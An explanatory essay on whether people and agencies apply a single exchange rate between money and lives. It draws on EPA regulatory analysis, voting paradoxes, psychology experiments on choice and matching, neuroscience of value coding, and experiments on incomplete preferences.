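Hubbell and Krupnick (2026) reply to EPA for the research institute Resources for the Future in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*. Hubbell once led the EPA team that built the agency's software for estimating such benefits. He and Krupnick point out that EPA had for decades published ranges and confidence intervals alongside its central estimates, and that expert panels had repeatedly reviewed its methods. EPA also argued that the benefits of cutting pollution below the national limit are too uncertain to include. Hubbell and Krupnick answer that the limit is a policy choice, and that the evidence indicates pollution still carries a risk of death below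 it.

Their best argument is that costs are uncertain too, since nobody can predict how cheaply industry will learn to comply, yet EPA still publishes them in dollars. Its analysis of the turbine rule contains six lines on that uncertainty. If uncertainty were a good reason to leave a number out, it would apply to costs as well as benefits.

An agency that priced no benefits and followed the total would reject every rule that cost anything, as if health were worth nothing. EPA does not have to follow the total, but an observer can still calculate a rate from its decisions. If it rejects a rule that would cost $200 million a year and prevent 40 deaths, it has declined to pay $5 million per death prevented. In this limited sense, the decision implies a price, even if no official ever wrote one down.

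But to calculate it, the observer needs to know how many deaths the rule would prevent, which a count of emissions does not show. If the true number is 20, EPA has declined to pay $10 million per death. An official may also disagree with the observer about the science. If she doubts that particles below the national limit kill anybody, she will reject the rule however much she values lives, and the calculation will make her look callous even though she may only be mistaken about the particles.

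Hubbell and Krupnick note that agencies often cannot legally base their decisions on the costs and benefits they have estimated. If a statute requires officials to adopt a rule whatever it costs, the exchange rate implied by the rule is no evidence of how those officials would trade money for lives.

Hubbell and Krupnick are right that leaving out benefits will favour weak rules. An agency that refuses to state a price still makes the trade-off, and its decision is harder for outsiders to check. These are good reasons for an agency to adopt a rate, whether or not anybody had one before.

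### Many officials, one decision

Eliasson, Börjesson and colleagues (2015) found in *Does Benefit-Cost Efficiency Influence Transport Investment Decisions?* that the ratio of benefits to costs strongly affects which roads Swedish civil servants choose. It affects Swedish politicians' choices only weakly, and only for small projects. In Norway, neither benefits nor costs seemed to matter. Governments in both countries tended to favour regions where they had strong electoral support. A single exchange rate fitted to all of Sweden's road decisions would therefore mix the choices of civil servants and politicians, who respond differently to benefits and costs.

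When Britain's government reviewed 68 road schemes in 1998, it published a table for each one with scores on five objectives: environment, safety, economy, accessibility and integration. In *The UK Roads Review*, Nellthorp and Mackie (2000) looked for the model that best reproduced the government's decisions and used it to infer the implicit weights on the objectives. Their method can show which objectives the pattern of decisions favoured, but not whether any minister would have recognised the weights.

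Even an institution's perfectly consistent rate may not reflect a collective valuation. For example, three officials might vote on safety programmes, with one willing to pay $4 million to prevent a death, another $9 million and the third $20 million. By majority vote, they would adopt every programme that costs less than $9 million per death prevented and reject every programme that costs more. Their agency's record would fit a single rate of $9 million, which two of the three officials reject. Replacing the third official with one who would pay $50 million would not change that rate.

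Voting can also produce the opposite result, where every official has a complete ranking and the agency has none. This time the three officials are choosing between a clinic, a flood wall and a bypass:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official 1 | Clinic | Flood wall | Bypass |
| Official 2 | Flood wall | Bypass | Clinic |
| Official 3 | Bypass | Clinic | Flood wall |

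Two of the three officials prefer the clinic to the flood wall, two prefer the flood wall to the bypass, and two prefer the bypass to the clinic. If they vote on one pair at a time, their decisions form a cycle that fits no ranking, even if each official measures all three projects on her own scale. So an inconsistent public budget doesn't prove that the people who set it don't each measure their values on one scale.

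## Whether people apply one exchange rate: psychology and brain studies

A public budget mixes the views of many officials, so an exchange rate is easier to look for in one person at a time. If someone has a rate between money and lives, it should come out the same however an experimenter asks for it, and something in their brain should compute it. Psychologists have looked for a stable rate in people's answers, and neuroscientists have looked for one in the firing of brain cells.

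### Choosing and matching

Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, asked for the same rate in two ways. Participants read that about 600 people died in traffic accidents in Israel each year, and that the transport ministry was considering two programmes:

| | Expected deaths per year | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Programme X | 500 | $55 million |
| Programme Y | 570 | $12 million |

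One group chose between the programmes, and 67 percent of them chose X. It saves 70 more lives than Y and costs $43 million more, so each extra life costs:

$43,000,000 / 70 ≈ $614,000

Anyone who has a rate and chooses X must therefore value a life at $614,000 or more.

Other participants did a task called matching, in which they saw the same figures with one cost missing and filled in the amount that would make the two programmes equally attractive. Someone who writes $40 million for X is willing to spend an extra $28 million to save 70 more lives, or $400,000 per life, so she should prefer Y when X costs $55 million, as it did in the choice task. Only 4 percent of the answers implied a preference for X. Most people's choices therefore implied a rate above $614,000 per life, while almost everyone's matching answers implied a rate below it.

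Carelessness alone would not produce this pattern. If nearly everyone valued a life at less than $614,000 but some people chose carelessly, their mistakes would raise the share choosing X from 4 percent towards the 50 percent that coin tosses would give, but not to 67 percent.

Cailloux and Destercke describe a second problem from the same research, about a polluted beach. One programme cleans it completely for $750,000 a year, and the other cleans part of it for $250,000. Of 104 people who chose, 48 percent took the complete clean-up, but only 12 percent of 170 people who did the matching task gave answers that favoured it. This is weaker evidence than the result of the traffic problem, because 48 percent is close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

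The usual explanation is that people choosing between options give extra weight to whichever consideration they think more important. Most people think lives matter more than money, and "X saves more lives" is an easy reason for choosing X. When people fill in a missing cost instead, they have to think about amounts, and they then give the money more weight.

A defender of the argument from choice can say that people do have a rate and that either choosing or matching distorts it. If choosing does, then the argument relies on poor evidence, because people's choices are a poor guide to their rates. If matching does, then surveys that ask people to name a sum for a reduction in risk are unreliable, and many estimates of the value of a statistical life come from such surveys. We can't tell from the two sets of answers which method to trust.

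Cailloux and Destercke conclude that people's preferences are incomplete. They count someone as preferring one option to another only if the attraction stays the same over a reasonable time and through irrelevant changes in how the options are presented. By that standard, a person whose answer depends on the method of asking has no preference between the two programmes. The standard is demanding, and they acknowledge that some researchers avoid the conclusion by studying only choices. A person might then have one complete ranking when she chooses and another when she fills in numbers, so the claim that she ranks the options would hold only for one way of asking.

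Changes of wording can have a similar effect. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the descriptions counted lives saved, 72 percent preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the descriptions counted deaths, only 22 percent preferred the same certain outcome, now described as 400 people dying. The experiment involved only lives, so it provides little evidence about an exchange rate between lives and money, but it does show that people can evaluate one outcome differently under two descriptions. Businesses seem to know this. According to a story that Tversky and Kahneman repeat, the credit card industry wanted shops to call any price difference a discount for cash rather than a surcharge for cards.

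### Trade-offs that people refuse

The hospital administrator in Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay comes from an experiment by Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*. The administrator can spend $1 million on a child's liver transplant or keep the money for other needs. Participants were angry with an administrator who kept the money. They also thought less of one who paid for the transplant after long thought than of one who paid at once. In another version, the administrator could save only one of two sick boys, and participants thought better of him if he took a long time to decide. Tetlock calls trading a life for money a taboo trade-off and trading one life for another a tragic trade-off.

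These results are good evidence of a social rule against openly weighing lives against money. They are weaker evidence about whether people have an exchange rate themselves, because participants were judging someone else. A person could have a rate, keep quiet about it, and condemn an official who admitted to having one.

People object less to a trade when it is described differently. Tetlock found that participants objected less to a decision to spend less on saving lives when officials justified it in vague moral language than when they spoke of costs and benefits. The decision was the same, so a fixed rate between lives and money could not explain the difference. He also found that many opponents of a market in human organs objected less when they heard that it was the only way to save certain patients and that the poor would be protected. But this gave them new facts as well as new words,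 and it turned a trade of bodies for money into one that saved lives, so even someone with a stable rate might change her mind.

Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues (2007) report a result that is harder to reconcile with a common scale in *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Conflict*. They described possible peace deals to Israeli settlers and to Palestinians. Some participants regarded what their side would give up, such as land, as sacred. Adding money to the deal made these people angrier, while a symbolic concession by the other side made them less angry. If money and land were amounts on one scale, adding money should never make a deal worse. The best reply is that the money changed what the deal meant. Similarly, offering someone cash to end a friendship is an insult, but offering them a better-paid job in another city is not, even if the move would end the friendship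 too. If this reply is right, an observer cannot value a deal by adding up its parts.

Some people refuse to name any price. Economists who ask how much money would compensate for damage to nature often get the answer that no sum would be enough. Analysts usually class these as "protest" answers and leave them out of the average, which removes many of the people who might not have an exchange rate. But it would also be a mistake to take every refusal literally. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000), Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner found that people who had called a value absolute often made exceptions when they thought of counterexamples, or when the harm was small or unlikely. Such exceptions show that the value does not have absolute priority, but not how much money the person would accept for it.

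### One number for two juices

Neuroscientists have found better evidence for a scale. In *Neurons in the Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value* (2006), Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded the activity of cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, while monkeys chose between varying amounts of two juices. A monkey that prefers juice A will still choose juice B if offered enough of it. If it switches at about three drops of B for one drop of A, its exchange rate is about three to one.

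*Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* describes three groups of cells found in such experiments. "Offer value" cells respond to the value of one of the juices on offer, "chosen juice" cells respond to which juice the monkey takes, and "chosen value" cells respond to the value of the juice it takes, whichever that is. If a monkey's rate is three to one, a chosen value cell should respond about equally when the monkey takes one drop of A and when it takes three drops of B. This looks very much like a common unit, and unlike a fitted utility function, it comes from measurements inside the animal.

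However, the same firing rate in an offer value cell can represent different values. The firing rises in a straight line with the value on offer, but the slope depends on the range of values available at the time. If a juice comes in amounts of up to 10 drops instead of up to 2, each extra drop raises the firing by only a fifth as much. Without some correction, this would bias the monkey's choices whenever the ranges changed. But the monkey's exchange rate between these juices stayed the same even when the responses of the cells that seem to compute it changed, so some later step in the decision must compensate.

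These recordings alone cannot show that the monkey uses the cells to choose. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, switched off a similar region in mice that were choosing between juices. The relative value of the juices then changed erratically and the choices became more variable, which is good evidence that the region contributes to such choices.

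Researchers studying humans mostly use brain scanners, which measure changes in blood flow across regions with huge numbers of cells. Levy and Glimcher (2012), in *The root of all value*, pooled thirteen scanning studies and found that activity in one part of the lower front of the brain rose with the value of different kinds of reward. Smith and colleagues (2010) found that activity in this area also tracked the rate at which people traded money for a look at attractive faces.

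Juices or snacks are easy to compare on a common scale. Both juices satisfy thirst, and a monkey can learn by tasting how much it likes each. A worker who weighs higher pay against a small risk of death has no such experience, and a scale that works for drinks may not work for her choice.

### Signals that only resemble value

The neuroscientists Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv doubt that cells in the orbitofrontal cortex encode value at all. In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021), they define value as a single number on one scale for all goods, which an option has whatever the alternatives are. They accept that many cells fire more when an animal gets something better. But better things also attract more attention and prompt more vigorous movements, and either could explain the firing.

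In an early experiment, cells fired weakly for a middling reward when the alternative was better and strongly for the same reward when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv think the simplest explanation is that these cells record the result of a comparison. If so, they cannot supply the values being compared. Defenders of a common currency reply that the cells adapt to the range of rewards on offer, and the stable preferences in the later juice experiments support them. But Hayden and Niv also point out that most cells in the region have no relation to value, and that some of the rest fire less for better options. With only three or four rewards in an experiment, the firing of cells that only identified each reward would sometimes correlate with value by chance.

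Hayden and Niv propose a test. If the cells measure value, they should respond to two offers of 0.1 millilitres of juice together as they do to a single offer of 0.2 millilitres. To their knowledge, nobody had tried this when they wrote. A 2025 scanning study, *Is the whole the sum of its parts?*, suggests that the results would be hard to interpret for more varied goods. Participants bid for snacks, other consumer goods and bundles of them, and they valued a bundle at less than the sum of its parts. Someone might bid $3 for each of two items but only $5 for both. Her bids could still lie on one scale, because having one item often makes another less useful. So a failure to add up would refute a common scale only if the experimenter also knew how much less useful the second item was.

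Hayden and Niv also describe a deeper difficulty, which they call "the neuroeconomic relativity problem". Experimenters can measure value only by what the animal prefers. To show that a cell encodes value and not just preference, they would need a case in which the two differ, but then they would have no way of knowing the value. Economists face the same obstacle when they try to infer a scale from purchases, and brain recordings do not remove it. But brain studies, unlike a list of purchases, allow researchers to interfere with a supposed scale and see what happens to choices, as Kuwabara and colleagues did.

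### Learning what to do without learning what it is worth

Animals could also choose well by learning which actions to take without learning what each action is worth. In actor-critic, a machine learning method, a "critic" estimates how much reward to expect in a situation, and an "actor" becomes more likely to repeat actions that turn out better than expected. Hayden and Niv give the example of four actions that bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor may end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It then always takes the third action, which is one of the best, but nobody could tell from its weights that the fourth is just as good or that the second is better than the first.

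An experiment by Palminteri and colleagues (2015) suggests that people sometimes learn in a similar way. Participants learned which of two options brought rewards more often, and which of two other options brought penalties less often. Then they chose between the worse of the rewarding options and the better of the penalising ones. The rewarding option was worth more, but participants tended to choose the penalising one, apparently because it had been the better option in its own pair.

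The psychiatrist and philosopher Chandra Sripada defends the common currency in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (2026). Sripada replies that such methods use a scale while learning, even if they don't use it when choosing. To adjust its weights, the actor needs a signal of how much better or worse things went than expected. If some rewards are food and others safety, the signal has to combine them into one number.

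Sripada is right about the methods, and Hayden and Niv grant that reinforcement learning requires rewards that can be added up. But engineers start by defining the reward as a single number, so any method for maximising it will contain one. Whether brains also learn from a single number is an empirical question, and Sripada has to rely on evidence that he admits is contested. Even if he is right about brains, the worker who takes a dangerous job may be acting only from habit. A single scale may have shaped that habit years ago, but her choice need not show how she would trade pay against danger if she weighed them today.

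Other critics of a common currency suggest that people may choose by heuristics, or rules of thumb, instead. Hayden and Niv compare these with the way honeybees choose a new home. About 20 features matter, such as size and shelter from the wind, but each scout checks only three or four of them, and badly, before advertising the site to the others. The swarm settles on the site that gains followers fastest. A human example is the "priority heuristic", in which people compare the options on the most important feature, choose one if it is clearly better, and otherwise go on to the next feature.

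Sripada answers that people still need some way to choose among heuristics. He cites experiments by Lieder and Griffiths in which people seemed to learn which strategy worked best for which kind of problem, weighing accuracy against time. On his account, people use a common currency to compare ways of deciding instead of the options themselves. He may well be right, but this doesn't support the argument from choice. Suppose a worker has learned that taking the safest job on offer usually turns out well and saves a lot of worry. She may have compared that rule with others on a scale, but her choice of job implies no rate at which she would trade safety for pay.

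### Values that apply only in context

The psychologists Lukasz Walasek and Gordon Brown argue in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (2023) that there is no universal scale for a brain to compute. In their view, people compare options only by "covering values", Ruth Chang's term for the standard that matters in a particular choice. They leave aside gambles and supposedly priceless goods such as human dignity, and argue that even everyday choices between jobs, flats or cameras lack a common scale.

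Walasek and Brown's main example is a university choosing between two candidates for a post. The first has an h-index of 62 (a measure of how often other researchers cite someone's work) and a teaching score of 4 out of 10. The second has an h-index of 40 and a teaching score of 7. The first candidate is better on research and the second on teaching, but the university cares about both. They hold that there is no higher standard, such as "academic quality", for judging whether 22 points of h-index outweigh 3 points of teaching, so the selectors must decide by either research or teaching.

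They do allow trade-offs within a single covering value. For example, extraversion and conscientiousness might both make someone a better teacher, with extraversion mattering more, so a very outgoing candidate could make up for being slightly careless. For research, conscientiousness might matter more. Each covering value would therefore need its own set of weights, whereas most models of choice have only one.

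Walasek and Brown admit that it is hard to prove that a universal scale does not exist, so they try to show that many puzzling results become less puzzling if people don't have one. For example, people are poor at putting consistent money values on health or safety. Ivo Vlaev and colleagues found in experiments that what people pay for pain relief depends strongly on how much money they have available at the time. If people had a common scale for money and pain, they should find such trades easy. Preferences also often reverse when an experimenter adds or removes an option, which would make sense if the change altered which covering value people had in mind. Walasek and Brown expect these reversals to disappear if participants know exactly which standard to apply, but they offer this as a thought experiment and have not tested it.

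If amounts of research and teaching cannot be traded off, the selectors need to know which candidate is better at research but gain little by knowing *how much* better. Walasek and Brown therefore expect people to store values as ranks. Vlaev's group had earlier described a class of psychological models that do not use values on a common scale, and several of them use ranks.

### One person as an electorate

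Ranks bring a problem that economists know from voting. In 1950 Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining voters' rankings of three or more options can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a consistent ranking whatever the voters' own rankings are.
- If every voter prefers one option to another, so does the combined ranking.
- The order of two options does not depend on how voters rank a third.
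- No single voter always gets their way.

Walasek and Brown treat a person's covering values as the voters. Someone choosing a flat might rank three flats on seven features, with 1 for the best:

| | Flat 1 | Flat 2 | Flat 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location, facilities and lighting (three features) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Parking and rent (two features) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Decoration and size (two features) | 2 | 3 | 1 |

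Flat 1 comes first on three features and the others on two each, and it also has the best average rank. But if somebody else takes flat 2, flat 3 beats flat 1 on four of the seven features. The person's preference between flats 1 and 3 has reversed, although neither flat has changed. If she always compares two flats at a time by counting features, she can also end up preferring one flat to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first, like the three officials who voted on a clinic, a flood wall and a bypass.

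Under Arrow's theorem, such inconsistency is possible, but a single person can easily avoid it. The last condition forbids letting one voter decide everything, because that would be unfair. But it isn't unfair for a person to always let location decide and use the other features only to break ties. Her choices would then be consistent, with no common scale and no exchange rate. So the theorem shows only that a person who uses ranks must either always put one value first or accept that some sets of options could lead her into inconsistency.

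Another objection is that ranks leave out information that people plainly use. Jonathan Baron imagines a pregnant woman with a dangerous brain infection who accepts treatment without hesitation, although it would raise her risk of miscarriage by 1 in 100,000. Baron takes this as evidence that people can make such trade-offs. Walasek and Brown reply, correctly, that she could reach the same decision by a rule that involves no trade-off. But the rule could not use ranks alone. Treatment is better for the infection and worse for the pregnancy whether the added risk is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 2, and at 1 in 2 she would surely hesitate. She must therefore take account of amounts, at least by treating some risks as too small to matter. She could do that without having a rate at which she would trade every level of one risk against the other.

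Walasek and Brown also consider the argument that evolution must have given people a common scale, because natural selection favors only reproductive success. They answer that evolution could have given people separate tastes, such as one for sweet drinks and one for symmetrical faces, without any way to trade one against the other. This shows that a common scale was not necessary, but one may still have evolved, and the juice experiments suggest that it did in at least some cases.

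### A scale that moves

Sripada thinks that Walasek and Brown have refuted only the economists' version of a common currency. That version is a utility function, which exists only if preferences are consistent, so preference reversals rule it out. Neuroscientists mean a process that gathers information about the options and places them on a scale. Attention and memory affect that process and can vary from one choice to the next, so it can produce reversals.

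He illustrates this with two job candidates whom selectors like equally. A has a better personality and B a better work ethic. When a third candidate who closely resembles A, called S, joins the list, selectors choose A much less often but B almost as often as before. In the model that Sripada favours, the selectors' attention moves back and forth between personality and work ethic, and each candidate gains or loses points until one has enough. Attention to work ethic helps only B, while attention to personality helps both A and S. In the simplest case, B still wins half the time, and A and S win a quarter each. The selectors have used one scale throughout, yet they have gone from choosing A and B equally often to choosing B twice as often as A.

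This is a fair answer to the claim that reversals rule out a scale, but the example does not show that the selectors have one. They would produce exactly the same proportions, without adding up anything, if they tossed a coin to decide whether personality or work ethic matters today and then took the best candidate on that feature, choosing at random between A and S when the two are almost equal. Steven Piantadosi and Benjamin Hayden made a similar point about brain scans: a rule based only on the feature on which the options differ most can imitate a standard utility model. Padoa-Schioppa replied that such a rule fails when the goods are of different kinds, because it requires comparing the size of a difference on one feature with the size of a difference on another. That is a good objection to this rule, but not to the coin toss, which requires no comparison between features.

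Sripada himself describes the evidence as "certainly not decisive". A 2026 review, *Subjective Values in Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, finds that researchers increasingly regard valuation as sensitive to context, and it lists as unresolved whether every choice requires combining everything into one value. The case for a single scale is strongest for choices that neuroscientists can repeat hundreds of times, such as those between two juices, and much weaker for rare choices between very different goods.

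Suppose Sripada is right that people place options on a scale whenever they choose, but the scale moves. Each participant in the traffic study might then have had a definite rate when answering, which choosing raised above $614,000 and matching lowered below it. An economist could still use such rates if she knew how much each way of asking moved them. But she can check them only against other answers from the same people, and the way of asking may have moved those too.

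## Experiments that let people decline to choose

Both ways of asking about the road safety programmes required participants to pick a programme or fill in a cost, even if they had no idea how much money a life was worth. A forced choice cannot show that someone has incomplete preferences, because a person who ranks X above Y and a person who cannot rank them will both tick a box. Answers that change don't show it either, because the changes may be mistakes.

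Outside the laboratory, people can often decline to choose. The economist Thomas Schelling once found two attractive encyclopedias in a bookshop, had trouble deciding between them, and bought neither. According to the version quoted in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, he would happily have bought one if the shop had stocked only that one. An experimenter who required him to pick one would have recorded a preference, even though he bought neither when he was free to decline.

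### Paying to put off a choice

*Choice, deferral, and consistency* reports two experiments at the University of St Andrews that let some participants decline to choose. The experimenters picked five headsets that cost about the same but had different strengths (one, for example, was wireless but came from a less familiar brand). Each participant saw all 26 possible menus of two to five headsets. One group had to choose every time, while the other could click "I'm not choosing now".

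At the end, a computer drew one of the menus for each participant, who then made a final choice from it. One participant in four won the headset they finally chose, plus some money. Winners lost part of this money if they had deferred choosing from that menu, and more if they had chosen a headset and then switched to another. In the first experiment, they started with £7 and lost £1 for deferring or £4 for switching. In the second, they started with £8 and lost 50p for deferring or £6 for switching.

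About a third of the people who could defer did so at least once, and those people deferred at nearly half of the menus. The experimenters then checked whether anyone had reversed a choice between two headsets, which breaks the weak axiom of revealed preference. *Supplement to "Choice, deferral, and consistency"* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) gives the results for everyone who passed a quiz on the instructions. In the forced group, 56 percent (73 of 130) never broke the axiom, compared with 72 percent (155 of 215) of those who were free to defer.

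Part of this gap arises because people who make fewer choices have fewer chances to contradict themselves. To correct for this, the experimenters simulated random choices from the menus where each participant had made a choice. In the slightly smaller sample used for this correction, 57 percent of the forced group and 71 percent of the other group were consistent. The simulated choices were almost never consistent for the forced group, but were consistent about 10 percent of the time for the other group. Subtracting these rates leaves 57 and 61 percent, so most of the gap disappears.

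A personality questionnaire provides better evidence. Participants rated statements such as "It is hard for me to come to a decision", and the experimenters compared the most decisive third with the least decisive third:

| Share who never broke the axiom | Decisive people | Indecisive people |
|---|---|---|
| Forced to choose | 70% | 47% |
| Free to defer | 72% | 78% |

Forcing a choice seems to have made only the indecisive people less consistent, which makes sense if they had to choose between headsets that they had not ranked. But each figure comes from only 40 to 57 people. Indecisive people also tended to defer more, so some of their advantage in the bottom row may again come from making fewer choices that could conflict.

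In a third experiment by Costa-Gomes and colleagues, 250 people chose between pairs of lotteries. Only 21 percent of the forced group and 27 percent of the others avoided choosing in a circle, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The first experiment also included menus with a single headset. Of the 147 people who could defer, 58 did so on at least one of these menus, though there was nothing to compare. Perhaps they didn't want the headset or had misunderstood the rules. The main analysis leaves these people out, but some of the remaining participants may have deferred for similar reasons.

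### Missing information or unresolved conflict

Amartya Sen distinguished two sources of incomplete preferences. Incompleteness is *tentative* when a person lacks information, such as which headset is more comfortable. It is *assertive* when she has the information but has not resolved a conflict between her values. For example, a woman might know everything about her possible lives in law and music and still be unable to rank them. Assertive incompleteness is the more serious problem for the argument from choice, because a person with tentative incompleteness may have a common scale and lack only the facts she needs to apply it.

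In the first headset experiment, participants could try out the headsets before their final choice, so deferring may have been a sensible way to wait for information. In the second, participants learned nothing new by deferring, yet they deferred about as often. This suggests that missing information was not the main reason they deferred. However, the second experiment also halved the fee for deferring, which may have hidden a difference.

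When no new facts are coming, paying to delay a choice makes sense only if a person hopes that thinking will help or wants to avoid the discomfort of choosing. Someone who is sure she will never resolve the conflict might as well pick a headset at once and save the fee. Experiments that charge for delay are therefore better at detecting tentative incompleteness than assertive incompleteness.

### Saying "I don't know"

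Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, let people say for free that they could not rank two options. Their 639 online participants compared gambles on whether a dictionary's "word of the day" would be a verb. One gamble paid $14 if the word was not a verb and $2 if it was. Participants could say that they preferred the first gamble, preferred the second, ranked them the same, or did not know how they ranked them. In another part of the session, they compared the same gambles but could only say which one they preferred.

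To encourage honest answers, Nielsen and Rigotti told participants that an algorithm would estimate their tastes from their answers and then choose between two further gambles for them. The algorithm ignored every "don't know", so someone who invented a preference risked getting a gamble she did not want.

39 percent of participants said at least once that they did not know, but they gave this answer in only about 3 percent of comparisons. They do not seem to have confused not knowing with indifference. When Nielsen and Rigotti asked them to compare a gamble with itself, 93 percent said they ranked the two the same. Participants also tended to report ties when two gambles had similar payoffs and to say they did not know when the payoffs were very different.

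Some participants may not have known how likely a verb was. Nielsen and Rigotti tested this by telling new participants the exact odds, and 37 percent still said "don't know" at least once, so missing information about the odds explains little. These people were probably torn between a higher prize and a safer one. That makes this the best evidence of assertive incompleteness in these experiments, though the prizes were at most about $20. Missing information can still add to people's indecision. When Nielsen and Rigotti hid some payoffs and wrote others as awkward sums, 76 percent of participants said "don't know" at least once.

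Forcing people to choose made them less consistent. About 4.0 percent of forced choices were part of a circle, compared with 1.7 percent of the strict preferences people stated when they could give any of the four answers. Including ties raises the second figure to 3.3 percent. When people had to choose, they also reversed 14 percent of the strict preferences they stated in the other part of the session.

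Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that such reversals are indirect signs of incomplete preferences. If one reversal is enough to count, 98 percent of participants have incomplete preferences. That figure is weak evidence, because each person stated about 45 strict preferences. If each preference had a 7 percent chance of being reversed by accident, about 96 percent of people would have reversed at least one. Accidents were probably common, since in about 11 percent of the comparisons where one gamble paid more whatever happened, people failed to say that they preferred it.

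People reversed their preferences most often on the comparisons for which others said "don't know", which is more telling. But people also make more mistakes when options are nearly balanced, and Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge that they cannot separate incomplete preferences from random variation. They conclude that forced choices probably reflect people's tastes fairly well in decisions this simple.

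### Ties, hedging and incomplete preferences

A person can also decline to choose by leaving the choice to chance. In a 2019 experiment by Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl, participants could choose a bet with known odds, choose a bet with unknown odds, or let a random device decide. Indifference could explain why a participant left one pair of bets to chance. But by the small-improvement test, a participant who was indifferent should choose the bet with known odds once those odds improve, so indifference cannot explain leaving several pairs with different known odds to chance.

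According to *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, half of the participants used the randomising device more than once. Some of them may have liked randomising, so Cettolin and Riedl ran a second experiment that asked people to pay a little for it. Among those who used the device more than once, half were never willing to pay and about a third always were. Cettolin and Riedl concluded that the first group behaved as a model of incomplete preferences predicts and that the second group liked randomising. If the proportions were similar in both experiments, about a quarter of all participants fit the model of incomplete preferences.

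People may also randomise to hedge, because mixing two uncertain bets protects them from putting everything on the wrong one. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, designed an experiment to separate hedging from incomplete preferences. They showed pairs of shapes to 218 students at the University of Toronto, who could each win 30 Canadian dollars by betting on the larger shape. For each shape, students said what known chance of winning would be as good as a bet on it, and they could give a range. For any chance within that range, a coin toss would decide between the known chance and the bet. The students also chose one of the two bets or a mixture of them.

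Suppose a student gives a range of 45 to 55 percent for both shapes. Halevy and colleagues can show that a taste for hedging does not explain her answers:

1. At a known chance of 55 percent, she accepts a coin toss between that chance and a bet on the left shape. If she ranks all her options, she must find the coin toss at least as good as the 55 percent chance.
2. The same is true of the right shape.
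3. If she likes hedging, or doesn't mind it, she must find an equal mixture of the two coin tosses at least as good as the 55 percent chance.
4. Half of that mixture is the 55 percent chance. The other half is a bet on the left or right shape with equal probability, which wins exactly 50 percent of the time because one of the shapes is larger.
5. The mixture therefore wins 52.5 percent of the time, and nobody who wants the money would find that as good as 55 percent.

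This reasoning assumes that students considered each question separately and that their preferences met a weak form of transitivity. Students mixed the two bets in 63 percent of rounds. Indifference could explain 32 percent of those rounds and hedging another 38 percent. Halevy and colleagues attribute the remaining 30 percent to incomplete preferences, though some of these may be mistakes.

One of their pairs consisted of two squares, and another of two rectangles with almost the same areas as the squares. Students bet correctly about equally often on both pairs. They could compare the squares by looking at one side, and half of the time they gave each square a 50 percent chance. The rectangles differed in both length and width, and students gave each a 50 percent chance only 18 percent of the time. They gave at least one range 54 percent of the time for the rectangles, compared with 32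 percent for the squares. Having to combine length and width seems to have turned many ties into failures to rank.

But the shapes do have a common unit, since area measures them both. The students all had the same goal, winning the money, and just didn't know which shape was larger, so the incompleteness in their preferences was tentative. This fits Donald Regan's view that hard cases are hard because of ignorance. It also shows that failing to rank two options is poor evidence that no common unit measures them.

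### How common are incomplete preferences?

In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, Gerasimou (2026) let participants pick several options from a menu if they liked them equally. One group could also avoid or delay choosing at a small expected cost. A complete ranking, with ties allowed, best explained the choices of 33 percent of participants, and incomplete preferences best explained those of 22 percent. No model he tested explained the choices of the other 45 percent well.

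Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, looked only at the group that had to choose from each of 50 menus of gift cards. A complete ranking fitted 72 percent of them well by his standard, which allowed up to 15 of the 50 decisions to be mistakes. Of those rankings, 83 percent contained at least one tie. An experimenter who lets people pick only one option may therefore mistake ties for inconsistency, and then mistake the inconsistency for incomplete preferences.

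Estimates also depend on how people can decline. Nielsen and Rigotti review several earlier experiments with money gambles, and their figures can be set beside those from the headsets:

| How participants could decline | Share who did so |
|---|---|
| Say "I do not know" and let the experimenter choose | about 10% |
| Pay a small fee to put off choosing a headset | 35% |
| Say "don't know" about a simple gamble, for free | 39% |
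| Let chance decide over a range of offers | 50–75% |
| Say "not sure", but still name a sum at which they would switch | 87% |

These experiments used different goods and asked different numbers of questions, so differences in how people could decline cannot explain all of the variation in results. Still, any estimate of the share of people with incomplete preferences needs to specify how researchers asked.

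### Evidence for complete rankings

Bouacida (2021), in *Identifying Choice Correspondences*, found no sign that incomplete preferences explain more participants' choices than complete ones. His 214 participants chose among four paid tasks, such as adding numbers and checking spelling. They could pick several tasks from a menu, with a bonus of up to one cent for picking more, and a computer then drew one of their picks. For choices made with the bonus, a complete ranking fitted 40 percent of participants, and allowing for incomplete preferences did not raise this figure.

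A different change to the theory raised it to 96 percent. In this model a person has a single complete ranking, but how far down the ranking she will go depends on the menu. She might accept only her favourite task from one menu and her top three from another. A model this flexible will fit more records whether or not it is true, though Bouacida reports that it still rules out a good deal.

This is evidence against Sen's maximiser, who would pick every task that is not worse than another. It is weaker evidence against hesitation, because Bouacida's participants could not decline. Someone who could not rank two tasks had to pick one or both, just like someone who found them equally good. The bonus may also have tempted people to add tasks they liked less. When participants had to pick exactly one task, 57 percent were consistent. More freedom therefore went with less consistency, the opposite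 of what happened with headsets, but people who pick several tasks also have more ways to contradict themselves.

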